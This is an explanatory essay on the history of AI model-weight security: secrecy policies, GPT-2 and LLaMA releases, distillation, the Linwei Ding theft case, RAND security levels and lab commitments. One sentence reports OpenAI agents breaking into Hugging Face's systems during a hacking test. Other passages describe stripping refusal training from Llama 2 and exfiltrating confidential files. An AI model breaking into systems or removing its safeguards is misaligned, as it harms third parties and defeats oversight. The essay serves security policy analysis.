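
*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether better security makes AI safer, as almost everybody in this debate who wanted secrecy assumed. It compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, nobody could profit or gain a military advantage from training one, so hardly anybody would pay to do it. AGI would arrive only if some rich group thought that everybody should have it and funded it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everybody would have a huge incentive to invest and race. Each improvement in security moves the world a little towards the second extreme.

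This applies Schumpeter's old argument about monopoly and innovation, which Bostrom had applied to publication, as a reason for weak security. In the racing model, good security raises the stakes of losing, because the loser can't copy the winner's AI. That acts like a higher e, which lowers the leader's safety level. But good security also protects the leader's lead, Δ, which raises it. The model takes the number of teams as given, although the prospect of a secure monopoly might also attract new ones.

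The post raised a problem with the argument. Governments could almost certainly steal models from the leading laboratories, and perhaps criminals and rival companies could too. On this reasoning, investors should have stayed away, but OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated goal of building AGI. The post's author was equally puzzled that anyone paid to build models and then gave them away.

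Theft would have to be much faster and more common than it is to discourage investment very much. Part of the reason is probably that investors don't need to keep a model secret forever. If one costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs, it pays for itself in five months, even if somebody steals it in the sixth. A foreign intelligence agency that copies it may use it for spying or weapons without taking any customers. A commercial thief would need computers to run the model and customers who didn't mind where it came from. Companies that give models away can also profit from related products, like the software firms in Bostrom's example that sell support for free programs.

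Weak security would then not slow the race, and it would still let people who might misuse the code get copies. The post leaves out misuse for brevity, but its author accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

The argument is also weaker when only one laboratory is deciding whether to improve its security. If every laboratory does so, the industry may attract more money, just as a general rule about publication can change everyone's incentives. But a careful laboratory that improves only its own security adds little to the rewards its rivals expect, and it keeps the lead it may need to finish its safety tests. A reckless laboratory can protect its lead in the same way, but it need not spend the extra time on safety.

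## What happened once laboratories had something worth stealing?

On 22 November 2018 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, announced that it would keep most of its research private. It was the first organisation in this account to adopt secrecy as a general policy, although it had nothing that a thief could have run. OpenAI withheld a working model three months later, and by 2023 people were passing the weights of large models around the internet.

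### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which results stay inside the institute unless somebody decides to release them, usually because they expect a particular safety benefit. Nate Soares, the executive director, described a much less direct danger than the theft of a seed AI. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an AI at a goal, and he couldn't tell whether a clearer theory would also help people build more powerful AI.

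He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for every result, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so nobody could use it to speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognize cats in photographs, but researchers relied on it heavily to develop the programs that can. MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might do harm if they were like probability theory, and it could take five or ten years to find out.

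Most of Soares's other reasons were about getting work done. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead tended to avoid thinking about it, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats where nobody expected to share anything. Writing up half-formed thoughts took time, and hardly anyone outside used them. Soares mentioned the physicist Michael Faraday, who left hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations. In 2001 the institute had also given practical reasons for working in private, but this time its stated reasons included the fear of helping the wrong people.

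Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less outside criticism, and would have less to show donors. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the institute had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, and he didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause. A critic could answer that wrong theories are usually corrected by outside readers. But the institute kept most of the work private, so outsiders couldn't judge whether secrecy had slowed the project down, or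 whether anyone could have used the results to do harm. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the institute's top priority was now public communication and policy change, in the hope that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

The policy probably withheld little that the leading laboratories would have used. Soares had pointed out that MIRI's insights were less likely to affect AI capabilities if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to AGI. Deep learning has driven most of the progress since. Anyone who stole MIRI's code in 2018 would have found programs written to test researchers' intuitions, and Soares warned that these would not soon do tasks such as sorting pictures of cats.

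### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Its founders had argued about openness in general terms since 2015, but in February 2019 OpenAI had to decide whether to release a specific model. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue almost any passage of English. OpenAI announced it on 14 February but released only a version about a twelfth of the size.

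OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam in bulk. These concerns had little to do with hard takeoff. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and used the time to look for misuse and let outside researchers study the smaller versions. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

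By then outsiders had published a rival to the full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, had trained his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after discussing the risks with others, including people at OpenAI. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained another with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put it online. This is very close to the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint made no difference once somebody else judged the same action differently. OpenAI had also protected little, because its published paper described the method and how the company had gathered the text, and a competent outsider lacked only the computing budget.

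Critics called the episode a publicity stunt, and the absence of misuse seemed to prove them right. Defenders replied that a harmless model was the right one to practise on. Both views can be true, though I think the simplest explanation for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 wrote too badly to help propagandists much. The experience did not make OpenAI more willing to release models. When GPT-3 followed in 2020, the company kept the weights private and sold access over the internet, which it said would bring in money and make it easier to respond to misuse.

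### LLaMA gets out

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the files to approved researchers for noncommercial use, a compromise between publishing them and keeping them private. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not get the files back.

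Meta had screened the applicants, which was the main safeguard in the early proposals too, but any one of those approved could pass the file on. If 1,000 approved people each independently had a 0.5% chance of sharing it, a leak would be over 99% likely. The person who posted the link need not have meant any harm. Many programmers thought the models should have been public from the start, and in July 2023 Meta itself released the next generation, Llama 2, to nearly everyone.

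Within days of the LLaMA leak, programmers had the smallest model running on a laptop. A Stanford team, which had a permitted copy, turned the same model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. The results were mostly harmless, but they are poor evidence about more capable models, because LLaMA could do little damage that people couldn't already do.

Early writers argued that someone with a copy could leave out the part that makes an AI safe. Weights can't be edited by hand like that, but someone who has them can train the safeguards away. Meta had trained Llama 2's chat versions to refuse dangerous requests. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) reported that his group, Palisade Research, removed that training for a few hundred dollars and called the result BadLlama. OpenAI expected such tampering when it prepared to release its gpt-oss models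 in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and tested that version too.

Open-weight models have also stayed close behind closed ones. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. If that is right, even a laboratory that guards its best model perfectly can expect the public to have one of roughly similar general ability within half a year. That lead would be too short for Bostrom's example of a control method that takes six months to build and test. The average may mislead, though, because an open model can match a closed one on general tests and still lag well behind in the abilities that make a copy dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. The gap also depends on companies continuing to give their models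 away.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Companies found a way to copy some of a rival model's abilities without access to its file. They send the model many questions, collect the answers and train their own model on them. Engineers call this *distillation*, and it is an ordinary technique when a company uses it on its own models. Alpaca, a small example of distillation from another company's model, was trained on 52,000 examples that its makers had generated with an OpenAI model.

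The best-known dispute began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which its terms of service forbid. In a paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied doing so deliberately. They acknowledged that the web pages in their training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model might have learned from those answers indirectly. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because deliberate and accidental training on such answers may produce models that behave alike.

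Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also argued that models copied in this way were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

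Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gives rich organisations another way to get other people's ideas, beyond those Hibbard expected. It is hard to prevent, because a company that sells answers has to hand them over. But it yields less than stealing the model's weights, which would give a thief all of the model's abilities at once. The copier needs a capable model of its own to start from, has to pay to train it, and gets an imitation of the abilities it thought to ask about.

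### Linwei Ding

In 2009 the institute's supporters had disagreed about whether thieves would ever come. By May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired by Google in 2019, had begun uploading confidential files from the company's network to his personal cloud account. He continued for about a year. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than two thousand pages. According to the indictment, he kept Google from noticing immediately by pasting material from source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

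The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the case covers model weights. Ding wanted to be able to build the machines that produce them. By early 2023 he was setting up a company in China, Zhisuan, and he told investors he could copy and modify Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be in the office.

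In 2009 Nick Tarleton asked why anyone who understood AGI well enough to steal it would not already have their own project. Ding's case suggests that the thief may be an employee who understands the work because he helps do it, and who steals it to start his own project. Ding also fits both the old fear of thieves and the old fear of companies, because he took the files deliberately but seems to have had the usual motives of a founder.

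A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

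On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that both Ding and the Justice Department are appealing, and that the department wants the espionage counts reinstated.

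The State Department went further than the court and, on 19 October, imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said that MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, had financed Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied investing. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

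The judge's description of the thief as feeble and disorganised is not reassuring about Google's security. If such a person could keep copying for a year at a company with one of the best security departments in the industry, a disciplined thief backed by an intelligence service would probably do better. The sentence is also short given how much such secrets might be worth to a founder, so it may not deter many people.

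An outsider has also broken into a leading laboratory. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed their technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In January 2024 the French company Mistral had a leak more like Meta's, when an employee of one of its early customers posted a compressed copy of an older model.

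None of these people broke in and took the weights of a leading closed model. Still, Ladish said in February 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights and other crucial secrets. He had no example, but argued that the public shouldn't expect to hear about such thefts. Leaked US National Security Agency records list many targets whose break-ins never became public.

### From good advice to security levels

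Ladish and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* in 2022. At the time, Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and one other person, both part-time. The essay is mostly an appeal to take the subject seriously. Its practical advice would suit any company: keeping devices up to date, using strong authentication, training staff and checking their backgrounds.

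Ladish and Heim thought people were usually the weakest part of a system. In 2020 hackers, probably teenagers, manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, possibly also teenagers, got into Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. Ladish later said the group stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees without needing advanced hacking tools.

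They also answered Alyssa Vance's old argument that powerful organisations tend to overlook what matters. A state only has to believe, rightly or not, that AGI is valuable to try to steal it, and by 2022 anyone could read the arguments for that in Bostrom's books. Even a state that dismissed AGI might break into the same laboratory to get a language model for propaganda or a code-writing model for hacking.

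In May 2024, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which turned the appeal for security into a specification. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking methods, such as running unauthorised code or using somebody else's password. Others involve suppliers, physical access to the machines, or bribing and threatening employees. One group applies only to AI and includes attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. They also defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

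| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by capable states | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

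The levels improved on the 2009 exchange, in which people argued about "thieves" but had different kinds in mind, because a company that claims level 3 is also telling everyone which attackers it does not expect to stop.

Many of RAND's recommendations rely on the weights being a very large file. RAND advises a laboratory to keep all copies on a few machines, let as few people as possible read them, and make everybody else use the model through a narrow interface. The laboratory can also limit how fast data leaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second would carry it out in under half an hour, but one capped at ten megabits a second would need about 18 days, during which somebody might notice. A thief can compress the file to perhaps a quarter of that size, so the cap can delay a theft by days but not prevent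 it. No such limit could have protected a project as small as Novamente's.

A comment on Ladish and Heim's essay suggests that cutting the number of people with access helps more than it may appear to. The commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, proposed that any change to the system should need approval from more people than the worst-case number of moles. If each employee has a 1% chance of being a mole, an access list of 100 people has a 63% chance of including at least one. Requiring two approvals lowers the chance of a breach to 26%, assuming any two moles would cooperate. With 20 people, the figures are 18% and under 2%. The risk may be lower still, because moles who work for different governments may not know of each other.

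Ladish's "informed guess" in early 2024 was that most laboratories were between security levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5, because the most capable states would make them priority targets. He cited RAND's interim report, which estimated that the necessary research might take as long as five years, and guessed that the cost would be around a third of a company's AI budget. A company that paid this when others didn't would fall behind, so he wanted governments to help. He also worried that anyone willing to steal a model under competitive pressure would be unlikely to carry out the owner's safety plan afterwards, a concern that recalls Yudkowsky's careless builder.

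### What the companies promised

Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale most directly. In its safety framework of February 2025, it recommended level 2 for a model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole field, and the company said much of their value depended on other developers following them too.

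Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. It described more than 100 measures, including requiring two people to approve access to model weights and capping the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. The security standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without a state's resources. It explicitly excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and the most sophisticated insiders, so the company could meet the standard and still expect the attackers who worried Ladish most to succeed.

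OpenAI's measures became public mostly through the press. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had begun keeping some of its technology on computers without internet access, checking fingerprints at certain doors, and letting employees discuss a secret project only with colleagues who had been told of it. The last rule compartmentalizes information as the Manhattan Project did, and it has the same weakness.

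Laws have since begun to require developers to describe their security. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. But readers can learn little from a published plan about whether it works, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details that would show this. Most of what people outside these laboratories know about their security comes from the laboratories themselves.

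Nobody in this group claims to have reached level 5. RAND's team judged it currently impossible and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic cited that judgement in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. This position is frank, but it leaves defence against the strongest attackers to a joint effort that does not yet exist.

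### Using a model without having a copy

Nearly everyone in the early debate assumed that using an AI required having a copy of the program. Today most people who use a leading model have no access to its weights. They send text to the company's computers and get text back, and the company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. The controlled review that a LessWrong commenter proposed in 2010 would have given a few experts similar access. Companies now offer remote access to hundreds of millions of customers, mainly because it is a good way to charge them.

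The hardware needed to run a stolen model also helps protect its owners. A thief would need about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the two-terabyte model from the earlier example, and more memory for the calculations. That rules out a "lone hacker in a basement" for the largest models, though not for the smaller open ones. A criminal group could rent the chips, and a company or a state could easily afford them. The cost is far below the $13 trillion that one LessWrong reader had calculated.

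A model can do damage even when its developer has the only copy. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

As their worry about hacking grew, laboratories also began in 2026 to give selected users fuller access to their models' cyber capabilities than the public had. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software helps the bank if the bank uses it before an attacker does. OpenAI started verifying the identities of security professionals in February. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen companies and to people who maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

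This brings back the old method of picking trustworthy people, but the company can now cut off an approved user's access the same day if the user is careless or loses a password. Meta could not do this with LLaMA. The arrangement works only while the weights remain under the company's control and no open model can do the same work. It also lets a private company decide which banks, hospitals and governments can defend themselves first, a power that Hibbard would have wanted the public to oversee.
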